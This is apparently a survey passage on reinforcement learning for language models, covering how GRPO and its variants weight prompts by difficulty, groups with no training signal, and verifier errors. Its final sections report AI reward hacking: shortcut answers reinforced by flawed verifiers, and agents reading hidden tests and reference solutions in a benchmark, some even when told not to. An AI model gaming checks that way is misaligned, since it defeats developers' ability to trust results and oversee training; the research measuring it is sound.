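GRPO gives a prompt with a 5% success rate 0.44 times the weight of a prompt with a 50% success rate. That is too little if every prompt should have the same coefficient, but 2.3 times too much if the goal is average accuracy, for which the right figure is 0.19. The term "difficulty bias" obscures this disagreement because papers define it differently. Liu, Chen and colleagues use it for the departure from the weighting that raw accuracy gives, whereas *DisCO* (2025) uses it for the whole coefficient, including the p(1 − p) of a method that doesn't divide, so by its definition removing the division makes the bias worse.

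Each standard reflects a choice about which gains matter. Equal coefficients would mean maximizing the average log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which has no upper limit, so training would keep pushing hard on prompts that the policy almost always solves. Raw accuracy counts a gain of one percentage point the same at every success rate, which suits a developer who will report an average score. Someone who wants the policy to start making progress on hard problems may prefer the arcsine, or one of the methods that give hard prompts even more weight.

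In small groups, the gap between the two algorithms is much narrower than the table suggests. At a success rate of 5%, most mixed groups of eight have exactly one correct answer, and the division multiplies the coefficient of such a group by 3.02, compared with 2 for an evenly split group. Averaged over random groups of eight in the one-parameter example, the coefficient at 5% is 0.25 times its value at 50% with the division and 0.19 times without it, so GRPO overweights the hard prompt by a factor of 1.3, not 2.3. The division also can't produce a training signal from a silent group, whose answers all have the same reward. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) shows that the division rescales but doesn't remove the errors that arise when training discards such groups.

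### The size of the shift on real problems

The effect of the division depends on how many prompts are near the extremes. Bay and Yearick used Big-Math, a dataset of 215,608 math problems with Llama-3.1-8B's success rate on each over 64 attempts. They assumed that a prompt's share of the training signal is proportional to its coefficient, and called a problem extreme if the model solved it less than 10% or more than 90% of the time.

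| Share of the training signal | Without division | With division |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme problems, very large groups | 13.9% | 24.7% |
| Problems solved 40% to 60% of the time, very large groups | 22.8% | 17.5% |
| Extreme problems, simulated training with groups of eight | 14.3% | 17.0% |

With very large groups, the division nearly doubles the share of extreme problems, but with groups of eight it adds less than three percentage points. Both calculations assume that the contrast has the same length for every problem, and neither separates extremely hard problems from extremely easy ones.

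The figures for groups of eight come from a simulation of 6,000 prompts whose starting success rates followed the Big-Math distribution. After 150 steps, the average success rate on the quarter of prompts that started out hardest was 0.99 with GRPO and 0.88 with Dr. GRPO. Part of this difference probably comes from Dr. GRPO learning more slowly on all prompts, so it is weaker evidence for dividing than it appears. The simulation applied the sampled gradients directly, so Dr. GRPO took smaller steps on every prompt unless it had a higher learning rate. In the large-group limit, raising a simulated prompt's success rate from 5% to 95% takes 3.0 times as many steps without the division, but even raising it from 30% to 70% takes 2.1 times as many. Roughly doubling Dr. GRPO's learning rate would remove most of the general slowdown and leave hard prompts about 1.5 times slower than with GRPO.

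The simulation also gave each prompt its own parameter, so progress on one prompt could not affect another. Every prompt can then reach a success rate of 1 under either objective, and the weights affect only how soon it gets there. A language model shares its parameters across all prompts, so more weight on hard prompts may slow progress on others or teach skills that carry over to them. Bay and Yearick acknowledge that a full language-model run is the natural next test.

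### Division as an adaptive step size

Ge, Liang and colleagues defend the division in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026; argument first presented in 2025) as a way to choose the right step size for each prompt. Gradient ascent treats the objective as linear near the current parameters. The more the objective curves, the smaller the step must be for this approximation to hold, so a standard choice is to make the step size inversely proportional to the curvature.

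Ge and colleagues prove that the curvature of a prompt's success rate, p, is at most a constant times the prompt's reward variance, p(1 − p). Because a step changes p, the limit on curvature has to hold throughout the region that the step might cross. In a suitable neighbourhood of the current parameters, their limit is proportional to the standard deviation, √(p(1 − p)), which supports dividing by the standard deviation rather than the variance. This division gives small steps on prompts whose success rate may curve sharply and larger steps on those where it is nearly flat.

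The actual curvature can be far below the theory's limit. In the one-parameter example, the second derivative of p is p(1 − p)(1 − 2p), which is zero at p = 0.5, where the variance is greatest, and largest in magnitude at about 0.21 and 0.79. Under the theory, evenly split prompts still warrant caution because their curvature could soon increase, even if it is currently low. When Ge and colleagues measured a proxy for curvature during real training, it correlated moderately with reward variance at the same training step (0.41). They found no significant correlation between measurements from different steps.

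Their proof that GRPO converges faster assumes exact gradients, a simplified policy with fixed features, and a single correct answer to each prompt. It also assumes that the features of different prompts are orthogonal, so an update on one prompt leaves all others unchanged. Bay and Yearick's simulation has the same property by construction. Ge and colleagues called this orthogonality assumption mild in their 2025 abstract. For the later version, they tracked gradients on GSM8K problems in a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Gradients from different prompts were nearly orthogonal at the start of training, but not by the end.

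Under these assumptions, GRPO has a better guarantee than plain mean subtraction if the rewards' standard deviation, averaged over prompts and training steps, is below 0.4. This condition is easy to meet because the standard deviation can't exceed 0.5 and many prompts soon become easy. However, the proof compares upper limits on how long each method takes to converge, so it doesn't establish which is faster in practice. It also measures convergence by the size of the gradient, which is small even on prompts that the policy almost never solves.

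The experiments give a more direct test than those on Dr. GRPO, because all methods subtracted the group mean and used the same optimizer, AdamW. One version divided by the group's standard deviation, another divided by the batch's, and a third didn't divide. On GSM8K, the 1.5-billion-parameter model learned equally fast in all versions for the first 100 steps. By step 300, training accuracy was higher with group division than with no division, by about three points on easy problems and about seven on hard ones. The gap then narrowed but didn't close. AdamW mostly cancels a uniform change in gradient size, so overall step size probably doesn't explain this result.

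The benefit of group division was less consistent in the model with seven billion parameters. In a single training run on the harder levels of MATH, group division did best on AMC, a mathematics competition. When the training set included all levels, the model could already solve most of it, and the final differences between the versions were smaller than the variation across three runs. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* claimed in a 2025 abstract that division consistently improves stability and convergence. The 2026 paper limits the benefit to training in which the prompts that still produce mixed groups differ widely in success rate. This makes sense because, if the groups' standard deviations are similar, dividing by the group's or the batch's gives nearly the same update.

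In the run with all levels of MATH, the best results came from a variant called IS-GRPO, which keeps the division but samples prompts in proportion to their standard deviation. On average, the sampling cancels the division:

σ × ∇p/σ = ∇p.

IS-GRPO therefore returns to the raw-accuracy objective and avoids wasting answers on already solved prompts. Its lead is some evidence for choosing step sizes and prompts carefully, but not for weighting hard and easy prompts more heavily than raw accuracy does.

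### Comparisons at larger scale

In the comparison mentioned earlier, *Magistral* found no significant difference between scaling within a group, scaling within part of a batch, and not scaling, either in benchmark performance or in how much answers lengthened during training.

Their data filtering may help explain the result. To select mathematics problems, they sampled 16 solutions to each from an existing model and removed problems that it never solved or solved too often. They repeated this with a stronger model, which left 38,000 of 501,000 problems. They also dropped silent groups from each batch. If the comparison used this filtered data, as seems likely, it included few of the extreme prompts on which the three methods differ most. It would then provide little evidence about training on an unfiltered collection such as Big-Math.

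Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, carried out the largest comparison. Their study used more than 400,000 hours of processor time in total, and most of its experiments trained a model with eight billion parameters on mathematics problems. Each batch had 48 prompts with 16 answers each. Every 100 steps, they measured the average success rate R on 1,000 problems that they had kept out of training, and fitted the curve

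R − R₀ = (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

where C is the computing time used so far, R₀ the starting success rate, A the ceiling that the curve approaches, and C_mid the time at which the policy has made half of its total gain. B describes how steeply performance rises. A method could thus learn quickly but level off early, or learn slowly and end up higher.

Khatri and colleagues tried the same kinds of scaling as Mistral AI, always after subtracting the group mean, and all performed similarly. In their final recipe, ScaleRL, they divide by the batch's standard deviation because it did slightly better and they considered it theoretically sound. They class normalization among the choices that mainly affect how efficiently a policy learns and hardly change its performance ceiling. Repeated runs of ScaleRL suggested a margin of error of about 0.02 for that ceiling, so they could have missed a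 difference of one or two percentage points.

In such a test, dividing by the batch's standard deviation is nearly the same as not dividing at all, because both scale every prompt in a batch by the same factor. Comparing either method with division by the group's standard deviation is more informative, but the evidence is mixed. Ge and colleagues found that the group division helped a small model. In the experiments described earlier, *Tricks or Traps?* found that the batch's standard deviation worked better than the group's when both versions subtracted the group mean. The two largest efforts found no clear difference. The group division seems to have at most a modest effect on average accuracy in mathematics, at least with ordinary group sizes.

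The mean success rate could still hide the effects of the difficulty bias. In theory, the group division should speed up progress on the hardest and easiest prompts and slow it on those in between, and these changes could cancel out in the average. Mean subtraction without the division also directly maximizes the measure Khatri and colleagues used, so a tie on it is slightly better for GRPO than it first appears. Reporting success rates on held-out problems separately by their difficulty before training would show whether the extra weight on hard prompts helps the model solve more of them.

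## Prompts that are always or never solved, and weights that favour hard ones

When every answer in a group receives the same reward, every advantage is zero, whether or not the algorithm divides by the standard deviation. If the policy solves a prompt with probability p and the G answers are independent, all of them are correct with probability p^G and all are wrong with probability (1 − p)^G. The chance of a silent group is therefore

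p^G + (1 − p)^G.

With groups of eight, the chance that all attempts succeed or all fail is less than 1% at p = 0.5, but 43% at p = 0.1, 66% at p = 0.05 and 92% at p = 0.01. The formula is symmetric, so a prompt solved 95% of the time provides no signal as often as one solved 5% of the time.

Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, again using Llama-3.1-8B's results over 64 attempts at each problem.

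| Answers per prompt | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of silent groups | 59% | 44% | 32% | 23% | 17% |

When they drew groups of eight directly from the recorded attempts, 43% were silent, so the formula fits well. The model never solved 4.0% of the problems and always solved 7.2%, and they conclude that this combined 11.2% would be silent at any group size. That conclusion is too strong, because a problem with a true success rate of 1% has a 53% chance of 64 straight failures. Larger groups would occasionally produce a success on such problems, but would take much more compute.

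The mix of groups that give no training signal, because their answers are all correct or all wrong, also changes during training. In Bay and Yearick's simulation, the share of such groups rose towards 100% as the policy mastered more prompts and answered more groups entirely correctly.

### What happens when training replaces silent groups

DAPO (Decoupled Clip and Dynamic Sampling Policy Optimization), a 2025 variant of GRPO, avoids updating on groups whose answers are all correct or all incorrect. According to Bay and Yearick, its dynamic sampling draws more prompts than a batch needs and keeps only the groups with mixed results.

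Filtering out groups that aren't mixed doesn't change the balance between prompts, even though it discards more groups from very hard and very easy ones. Let q be the chance that a prompt's group is mixed, and u the average update from a mixed group. Without the filter, each draw of the prompt contributes q × u on average, because groups that aren't mixed contribute nothing. If other prompts from the same dataset replace the discarded groups, each draw still contributes q × u. The batch contains more mixed groups, so every prompt's contribution grows by the same factor. On Big-Math with groups of eight, that factor would be 1/0.56, or about 1.8.

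Resampling the same prompt until its group is mixed instead makes the prompt contribute u every time, so its weight rises by a factor of 1/q. With groups of eight, the factor is 1.01 at p = 0.5, 3.0 at p = 0.05 and 12.9 at p = 0.01, and very easy prompts gain just as much weight as very hard ones. The average number of groups needed rises by the same factor. On very hard prompts, q is close to Gp, so if the algorithm subtracts the mean without dividing by the standard deviation, the expected update is roughly proportional to ∇p/p, which is the gradient of log p.

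In Bay and Yearick's simulation, a version that resampled silent groups improved the hardest quarter of the prompts faster than GRPO did, but needed 3.5 times as many samples. The simulation updated a separate parameter for every prompt at each step, so it seems to have resampled the same prompts. Part of the gain may therefore come from the extra weight that resampling gives those prompts, which replacing them with other prompts doesn't provide.

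### A bias that appears only among mixed groups

*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* argues that silent groups distort training even when nobody replaces them. The estimated advantage of an answer with reward r is r − p̂, where p̂ is the group's observed success rate, while the ideal advantage is r − p, where p is the true success rate. The paper proves that, among mixed groups, the estimate is too low on average when p is below one half, correct at one half, and too high above it.

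The proof follows from the average of p̂ in mixed groups:

E[p̂ | mixed] = (p − p^G) / (1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G).

At p = 0.05 and G = 8, this is 0.05/0.34, or about 0.15. It is higher than p because a mixed group of eight has at least one correct answer, so its observed success rate is at least 0.125. Subtracting 0.15 instead of 0.05 makes the estimated advantages about 0.10 too low on average. The paper concludes that training gives too little credit to correct answers on hard prompts and too small a penalty to wrong answers on easy prompts.

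Separating correct from wrong answers changes the picture. The table uses the paper's formulas for p = 0.05 and G = 8.

| Answer | Ideal advantage | Average in mixed groups | Average in all groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | +0.95 | +0.83 | +0.83 |
| Wrong | −0.05 | −0.145 | −0.044 |

A correct answer's advantage is understated by the same amount whether or not we count the silent groups. The shortfall comes from the harmless factor (G − 1)/G, which gives 0.95 × 7/8 = 0.83 instead of 0.95. Leaving out the silent groups makes the average penalty for wrong answers almost three times the ideal one.

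Mean subtraction is unbiased up to that constant factor when averaged over all groups, because the large updates from mixed groups make up for the zero updates from groups whose rewards are all the same. In the one-parameter example, the true gradient at p = 0.05 is p(1 − p) = 0.0475. Mixed groups occur 34% of the time and give an average update of 0.124, about 2.6 times the true gradient. The average over all groups is therefore 0.042, which is seven eighths of the true gradient.

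*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* acknowledges that the group mean is unbiased over all groups. It restricts the theorem to mixed groups, which contain both successes and failures, because only they change the policy. But the expected update has to include the groups whose update is zero. The bias in mixed groups affects the balance between prompts only if training resamples the same prompt, and then it gives hard prompts more weight, not less.

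The paper also compares advantages estimated from 8 and from 128 answers to problems in the MATH dataset, and reports a substantial bias. The theorem predicts that the two estimates will differ among mixed groups. With 128 answers, a prompt at p = 0.05 is silent only 0.1% of the time, so the average observed success rate in mixed groups is almost exactly 0.05. But showing a bias in the expected update would require averaging over many groups of eight, including silent ones.

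### A correction based on past accuracy

The proposed correction, HA-DW (History-Aware Adaptive Difficulty Weighting), keeps a running estimate C of the policy's accuracy across batches. It multiplies each advantage by

λ exp(± |p̂ − C|)

where λ is a constant. If the policy does worse on a prompt than C, the sign is plus for correct answers and minus for wrong ones. On prompts where the policy does better than C, the signs are reversed. Suppose C is 0.5 and one of eight answers is correct. Apart from λ, HA-DW multiplies the correct answer's advantage by 1.45 and the wrong answers' advantages by 0.69.

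With λ = 1 and p = 0.05, this moves each wrong answer's advantage from −0.125 to −0.09, closer to the ideal −0.05. But it moves the correct answer's advantage from 0.88 to 1.27, well past the ideal 0.95. In the one-parameter example, together these changes enlarge the update from this mixed group by about 40%, although such updates are already too large on average. HA-DW therefore works more like extra weight for rare outcomes than like a bias correction. The paper's proof that it reduces the conditional bias also holds only if λ is in a suitable range, which varies with the prompt and the answer, whereas training uses one constant.

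HA-DW still raised the average score on five mathematics benchmarks in all nine cases tested (three models with three algorithms each), by 0.9 to 2.9 points. For GRPO on Qwen3-4B-Base, the average rose from 46.5 to 48.7. On MATH500, a test set of 500 competition problems, GRPO performed similarly with and without HA-DW on easy problems (level 1) and medium ones (levels 2 and 3), but 3.4% better with HA-DW on hard ones (levels 4 and 5).

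The paper treats this as indirect evidence of the bias, but any method that usefully emphasizes hard prompts could produce the same pattern. The running estimate contributed less than the weighting. Fixing C at 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6 gave 47.8 to 48.1, which achieved more than half of the improvement.

### Weights chosen openly to favour hard prompts

Other methods change the weights without presenting this as the removal of a bias. Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis (2026), in *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, multiply the mean-subtracted advantage by a function ω of the observed success rate:

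A = ω(p̂) (r − p̂).

Linear-R uses ω = 1/p̂, so the contrast between correct and wrong answers has the coefficient 1 − p̂. Sqrt-R uses the coefficient √(1 − p̂). Plateau-R uses a coefficient of 1/2 when fewer than half of the answers in a group are correct, and GRPO's coefficient otherwise. When every answer in a group is wrong, all three methods lower the probability of those answers, whereas GRPO does nothing.

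Maximum-likelihood reinforcement learning (MaxRL) arrives at nearly the same weights from a different starting point. Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, propose to maximize the average of log p instead of p. The *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* project page expands log p as a series:

log p = −[ (1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + … ].

The gradient of the first term alone is ∇p, the update of ordinary reinforcement learning. Each further term adds weight to hard prompts.

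In practice, the algorithm averages ∇log π over the correct answers only and skips the group if there are none. As *ANCORA* (2026) explains, this estimates ∇log p without bias when there is at least one success. Over all groups, the expected update is therefore

[1 − (1 − p)^G] ∇log p,

which is also what the first G terms of the series give. At p = 0.05, groups of eight give a small gain in success rate 6.7 times the weight it has under raw accuracy. That is a third of the log objective's full factor of 20, because two thirds of the groups are silent. *ANCORA* also subtracts the group mean, and its advantage for mixed groups is then (r − p̂)/p̂, exactly that of Linear-R.

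*Harder Is Better* (Dai, Ji and colleagues, 2026) proposes DGPO (Difficulty-Aware Group Policy Optimization), whose more cautious first step is to divide by the mean absolute deviation of the rewards instead of the standard deviation. With rewards of 0 and 1, this deviation is 2p̂(1 − p̂), so every mixed group gets a coefficient of one half. DGPO then multiplies each group by a weight proportional to exp(−p̂/T), where a smaller T favours hard prompts more strongly.

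The table compares the coefficients in groups of eight, relative to an evenly split group.

| Method | 1 of 8 correct | 4 of 8 | 7 of 8 | Update if all are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean subtraction only | 0.44 | 1 | 0.44 | no |
| GRPO | 0.66 | 1 | 0.66 | no |
| DGPO before its extra weights | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 | no |
| Plateau-R | 1.00 | 1 | 0.66 | yes |
| Sqrt-R | 1.32 | 1 | 0.50 | yes |
| Linear-R | 1.75 | 1 | 0.25 | yes |
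| MaxRL with mean subtraction | 1.75 | 1 | 0.25 | no |

Giving a single success a large weight also magnifies the effect of verifier errors, because on a very hard prompt that success may be a wrong answer that the verifier accepted.

### When the extra weight helps

Heckel and colleagues found that the benefit depends on where training starts. They first trained a three-billion-parameter base model on arithmetic puzzles that require combining given numbers to reach a target. The model initially answered 2.5% correctly. GRPO and plain mean subtraction raised this to about 74%, while Linear-R and Plateau-R raised it to about 80%, and Linear-R's result held across three runs. On GSM8K, where the model started at 1.3%, Plateau-R did slightly better than GRPO.

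The advantage disappeared with models that were already good at reasoning. On MATH, an instruction-tuned Llama model rose from 38% to between 53% and 56% with every weighting. The choice of weighting also made no notable difference for a reasoning model trained on harder mathematics problems.

On the arithmetic puzzles, all methods improved at a similar pace for the first 150 to 200 steps, up to about 74%. The method with asymmetric weights then kept improving on the remaining hard prompts, while the others levelled off. On MATH, the extra weight applied to few prompts late in training, because few had low but nonzero success rates.

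The groups with only wrong answers are harder to interpret. By the baseline proof, pushing down an average wrong answer moves the policy in the direction ∇p/(1 − p), while pushing up an average correct answer moves it in the direction ∇p/p. At p = 0.05, the push from a correct answer is 19 times as strong. If p is zero, ∇p is zero too, and pushing down wrong answers adds only noise. This noise may be why Heckel and colleagues had to ignore all-wrong groups for the first 50 or 100 steps on GSM8K, where these groups dominated the gradient. But on the arithmetic puzzles, giving such groups no weight made Plateau-R less stable and less accurate, though still better than GRPO. Pushing down common wrong answers may have helped there by making the policy try a wider range of answers.

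Heckel and colleagues also worked out which weighting raises a single prompt's success rate, p, fastest. In their model, p grows at a rate proportional to p(1 − p)ω(p), where ω(p) is the weight, and the total of ω(p) over all success rates is fixed. GRPO's weight, 1/√(p(1 − p)), is best for minimising the number of updates. Sqrt-R is best if sampling is the main expense and a useful update on a hard prompt takes about 1/p samples. The GRPO result depends on fixing the total of ω(p), and fixing the total coefficient on the contrast instead would make equal coefficients optimal. The model also treats each prompt separately, so it ignores any transfer between prompts.

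Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry*, tested more directly when to favour hard prompts. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH with groups of eight, and divided GRPO's advantages by √p̂ to favour hard prompts or by √(1 − p̂) to favour easy ones. Favouring hard prompts worked best on AIME 2025, the hardest test, but favouring easy ones was slightly better for single attempts on AMC23 and MATH. Early in training, the version that favoured easy prompts improved fastest, but the one that favoured hard prompts did better later.

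This seems to conflict with the finding that hard-prompt weights help models that start from almost nothing, but both studies are consistent with these weights helping once the policy has learned the basics. In the arithmetic experiment, the weights made a difference only in the second half of training, and on GSM8K they needed a warm-up without the all-wrong groups.

Yu and colleagues' method, A-GRAE (Asymmetric Group Relative Advantage Estimation), makes this shift automatically by mixing the two versions and increasing the share of the hard-prompt version as the batch's average reward rises. It also shrinks the advantages of correct answers while the average reward is low, to encourage exploration. The table shows the percentages for success in one attempt and for at least one success in 256 attempts.

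| Test | GRPO, 1 attempt | A-GRAE, 1 attempt | GRPO, 256 attempts | A-GRAE, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 76.5 | 78.3 | 95.0 | 96.5 |
| AMC23 | 60.2 | 62.6 | 92.5 | 97.5 |
| AIME 2025 | 10.3 | 11.3 | 46.7 | 56.7 |

When Yu and colleagues tested the two parts separately, the difficulty schedule mainly improved single-attempt results, while the smaller advantages for correct answers mainly improved results over many attempts. Difficulty weighting therefore probably contributed little to the striking gain on AIME 2025, which amounts to only three more problems out of 30.

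DGPO raised the same Qwen model's average on six mathematics benchmarks from 37.6 with GRPO to 39.8, with gains on every one. The smallest gain, one point, was on a set of olympiad problems, so the improvement wasn't concentrated on the hardest tests. Changing the data helped more. Dai and colleagues had a stronger model make the training problems harder without changing the answers, for example by adding an irrelevant story or replacing a number with a problem that has to be solved to find it. Training on the rewritten problems without DGPO raised the average to 41.0, and adding DGPO raised it to 42.2.

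These studies use different models and tests, so we can't rank the methods by their reported gains. It's also unclear whether favouring hard prompts more strongly is better. *RL2ML* (2026) points out that moving closer to the likelihood objective isn't necessarily best when training is limited. It proposes a continuous family of weights that runs from raw accuracy through log p to even stronger emphasis on hard prompts.

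*Enhancing Multi-Modal LLMs Reasoning via Difficulty-Aware Group Normalization* focuses more on unstable scaling than on favouring hard prompts. It introduces Durian, which sorts image-based tasks by visual complexity and by the model's confidence. Durian then uses one standard deviation for all tasks of similar difficulty, so that a group with nearly uniform rewards doesn't get inflated advantages. The paper reports an average improvement of 11.3% on five benchmarks. Durian still subtracts each group's own mean, so advantages are zero when all the rewards in a group are the same.

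### A critic that sees the solution

A critic can give a signal even when every answer in a group gets the same reward, because its baseline doesn't come from the group. If all eight answers are wrong but the critic predicted a success rate of 0.2 at some point in an answer, the advantage there is −0.2. The critic's separate prediction at each token can also show where an answer went wrong.

A good critic is hard to train. Venkatraman and colleagues give it information that the policy doesn't have, such as the correct solution or the other answers to the same prompt with their rewards. They call this critic a privileged value function. By the baseline proof, the extra information doesn't bias the update.

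In another experiment, besides those on the puzzle and Sudoku, the policy had to predict a program's output from its input, or find an input that produces a given output. An ordinary critic did slightly worse than the group mean, while a critic that saw the other three answers and their rewards did better than both. Across all tasks, the privileged critics also explained more of the variation in rewards than ordinary critics did. Both this gain in prediction and the improvement in training were largest on Sudoku.

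An ordinary critic often predicts rewards poorly early in training, so Venkatraman and colleagues also propose TETHER, which mixes the mean reward of the other answers with the critic's prediction. Training starts with the mean alone and adjusts the mixture after each batch to best predict rewards. TETHER beat the ordinary critic on all four tasks, but did worse than the group mean on Sudoku.

They did not report results by prompt difficulty, so the experiments don't show whether critics help most on prompts with many silent groups. If the policy never succeeds, a critic can't help for long, because it learns to predict zero and the advantages vanish again. For a set of formal mathematics problems, Venkatraman and colleagues had to switch to a newer model because the original one received no training signal.

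### Learning a task that starts with no successes

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, studied such a case with a graph puzzle. The graph is star-shaped, with several branches leading from a central node. The model receives a list of connections and must give the path from the centre to the end of one branch. With ten branches of ten nodes each, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never produced a correct answer in training.

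Dr. GRPO learned nothing, as expected. Three methods designed for sparse rewards also failed. Two of them reward individual steps based on whether they make eventual success more likely, which gives no signal if every continuation fails. When Prakash and Buvanesh had a stronger model complete the answers, step rewards were nonzero 50% to 60% of the time, but the policy's answers still often degenerated into repeated words or characters. The third method, which rewards at least one success among several attempts, became unstable or stayed at zero.

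Mixing in an equal number of easier puzzles solved the problem without any change to Dr. GRPO, but only with suitable puzzles.

| Puzzles added to the hard ones | Learned the hard puzzle? | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| 5 branches of 5 nodes | yes | a search that carried over |
| 2 branches of 5 nodes | no | to explore only two branches |
| 5 branches of 2 nodes | no | to look up a connection without backtracking |
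| All three kinds | yes | to solve every kind in the mixture |

In the two failed mixtures, the average training reward stalled at about 0.5 because the model solved only the easy half. The useful puzzles were easy enough to solve sometimes but still required the model to follow a branch, go back and try another. A model trained only on puzzles with five branches of five nodes solved about 65% of the hard puzzles.

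The hard puzzles gave no signal at first, so the early progress must have come from parameters shared with the easier ones. Simulations with a separate parameter for each prompt leave out this kind of transfer. Prakash and Buvanesh recommend including every available level of difficulty, since it's hard to know in advance which easy tasks teach the right skill. They tested only one small model on one kind of puzzle, so this approach may not work as well for mathematics or programming.

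If developers permanently remove all prompts that the starting model never solves, they therefore lose those it would later learn to solve by training on easier tasks. Dynamic sampling can bring such prompts back once they produce a mixed group, but until then it has to keep spending compute on failed attempts.

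## Wrong answers that pass the check on very hard tasks

On a prompt that the policy almost never solves, training depends on the few attempts that pass, and some of those passes may be mistakes by the verifier. Suppose a verifier accepts every correct answer but also accepts a share f of the wrong ones. A fraction p of all answers then passes deservedly and a fraction (1 − p)f passes by mistake, so the share of rewarded answers that are wrong is

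(1 − p)f / [ p + (1 − p)f ].

With f = 2%, 10,000 answers give these results:

| Success rate | Correct passes | False passes | Share of passes that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9,000 | 20 | 0.2% |
| 50% | 5,000 | 100 | 2% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 180 | 15% |
| 1% | 100 | 198 | 66% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 200 | 95% |

The verifier is equally accurate in every row, but an answer that gets a reward of 1 is very likely correct at the top of the table and very likely wrong at the bottom.

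Real error rates vary widely. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of verifier errors. On one set of mathematics problems, a rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers, while a language model acting as judge accepted 33.6% of them. At the judge's rate, 97% of passes would be false at p = 0.01. Verifiers may also reject a larger share of correct answers on hard problems. One verifier in the survey rejected 49% of correct answers in the hardest quarter of its problems and 0.6% in the easiest. Rejecting half of the correct answers would raise the share of passes that are false from the table's 66% to 80%.

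### Random errors and repeatable ones

When only one answer in a group passes, GRPO gives it an especially large advantage, whether or not it is correct. Schemes that favour hard prompts give it even more weight. At p = 0.01, a check that accepts 2% of wrong answers also raises the share of groups of eight with at least one pass from 8% to 22%, and most of these groups have exactly one.

The policy can still learn the right thing if the errors are random. Any given wrong answer then gets an average reward of 0.02, and a correct one gets 1. The prompt's mean reward is about 0.03, so on average correct answers have a large positive advantage and wrong ones a slightly negative one. If the advantage is computed only by subtracting the mean, the expected update is 98% of what a perfect verifier would give, at any success rate.

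Wrong answers that pass the check add noise to training. If the length of ∇log π has little to do with whether an answer is correct, training needs about three times as many answers for the same precision at p = 0.01, but only 4% more at p = 0.5. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) similarly finds, in a more general model, that random errors mainly slow learning as long as the verifier accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones.

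Errors that the policy can repeat are more dangerous. Suppose the 2% of wrong answers that pass all use the same shortcut, and the verifier always accepts it. The shortcut then earns as much as a correct answer. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, give the resulting dynamics for a simple policy with separate parameters for each prompt. If two equally rewarded answers have probabilities π₁ and π₂, and V is the share of all answers that pass, log(π₁/π₂) changes at a rate proportional to

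(π₁ − π₂)(1 − V).

So whichever answer starts out more common increases its lead. At p = 0.5, the correct answer starts out 50 times as common as the shortcut. At p = 0.01, the shortcut starts out twice as common as the correct answer. The two start out equally common at a success rate of about 2%.

In a language model, prompts share parameters, so the verdict on a shortcut in one task affects its use in others. A prompt that accepts the shortcut pushes it up with an advantage of 1 − V, and one that rejects it pushes it down with −V. If a share u of the prompts accept it, the average push is

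u(1 − V) − (1 − u)V = u − V.

Training reinforces a shortcut when it passes the check more often than the policy's average attempt. If the pass rate is 3%, a shortcut that works on 5% of prompts is reinforced, but if the pass rate is 50%, it would have to work on more than half of them. This rule describes only one part of the update, and it assumes that the policy is equally likely to try the shortcut on every prompt.

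Li and colleagues trained a tiny network on 64 multiplication problems to test the effect of problems sharing an accepted wrong answer. At the start, wrong answers made up about 13% of the probability the network gave to rewarded answers. Training lowered this share to 2.5% when the verifier accepted each wrong answer on only one problem. When it accepted the same wrong answer on every problem, the share after training averaged 16%, though the ten runs ranged from 2% to 56%. They didn't compare easy and hard sets of problems, so the prediction that low pass rates help shortcuts remains untested.

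Gupta and Joshi also conclude that the harm from an error depends more on whether the policy can reproduce it than on how often it occurs. In one experiment they review, a verifier that accepted any answer containing a certain keyword left accuracy at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a clean verifier. But a keyword that worked only half the time gave the policy too little advantage to exploit.

Flaws that arise naturally may be less harmful than planted ones. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) describes training three families of models against programming tests with ordinary gaps. The share of false passes didn't grow in any family, and in one it fell. But these are averages over all tasks, and on some tasks the gaps still let code with real bugs earn reward.

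### Gaming rises with difficulty

The calculation above keeps f constant. If models game the check more often when a task is difficult, f rises as p falls, and the share of false passes grows even faster.

Gaming, often called reward hacking, means satisfying a check while defeating its purpose. It is hard to detect from an agent's answers alone. Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, therefore planted opportunities for it in 89 programming and computing tasks by putting each task's reference solution and hidden tests in a folder that the agent could find. Software recorded every access to the folder. The table gives the percentage of runs with an access. This is a lower bound on gaming, because agents can cheat in other ways. It isn't the rate of false passes, since an agent may open the files and still fail.

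| Model | No instruction | Told to avoid unintended solutions | Told not to read the folder |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5 | 15.9 | 0.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9 | 25.0 | 4.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7 | 11.8 | 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7 | 17.4 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7 | 59.8 | 16.3 |

The first column is the hardest to interpret because a notice in the folder explained what the files were for but didn't explicitly forbid reading them.

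Roth and colleagues sorted the tasks by difficulty, using the average time models took to solve them legitimately in successful runs with the explicit ban. The 40 easy tasks took up to five minutes, and the 27 medium tasks took five to 15 minutes. They classed the remaining 22 as hard, including any task that no model solved.

In the runs with the general warning, gaming rose with difficulty on average across the five models. That average depends heavily on Gemini, which accounts for 52 of the 113 flagged runs. Solving time is a rough measure of difficulty because some tasks involve slow computation. Longer runs also give an agent more chances to come across the files. Half of the first accesses came in the first quarter of a run, so many agents probably didn't turn to the folder as a last resort.

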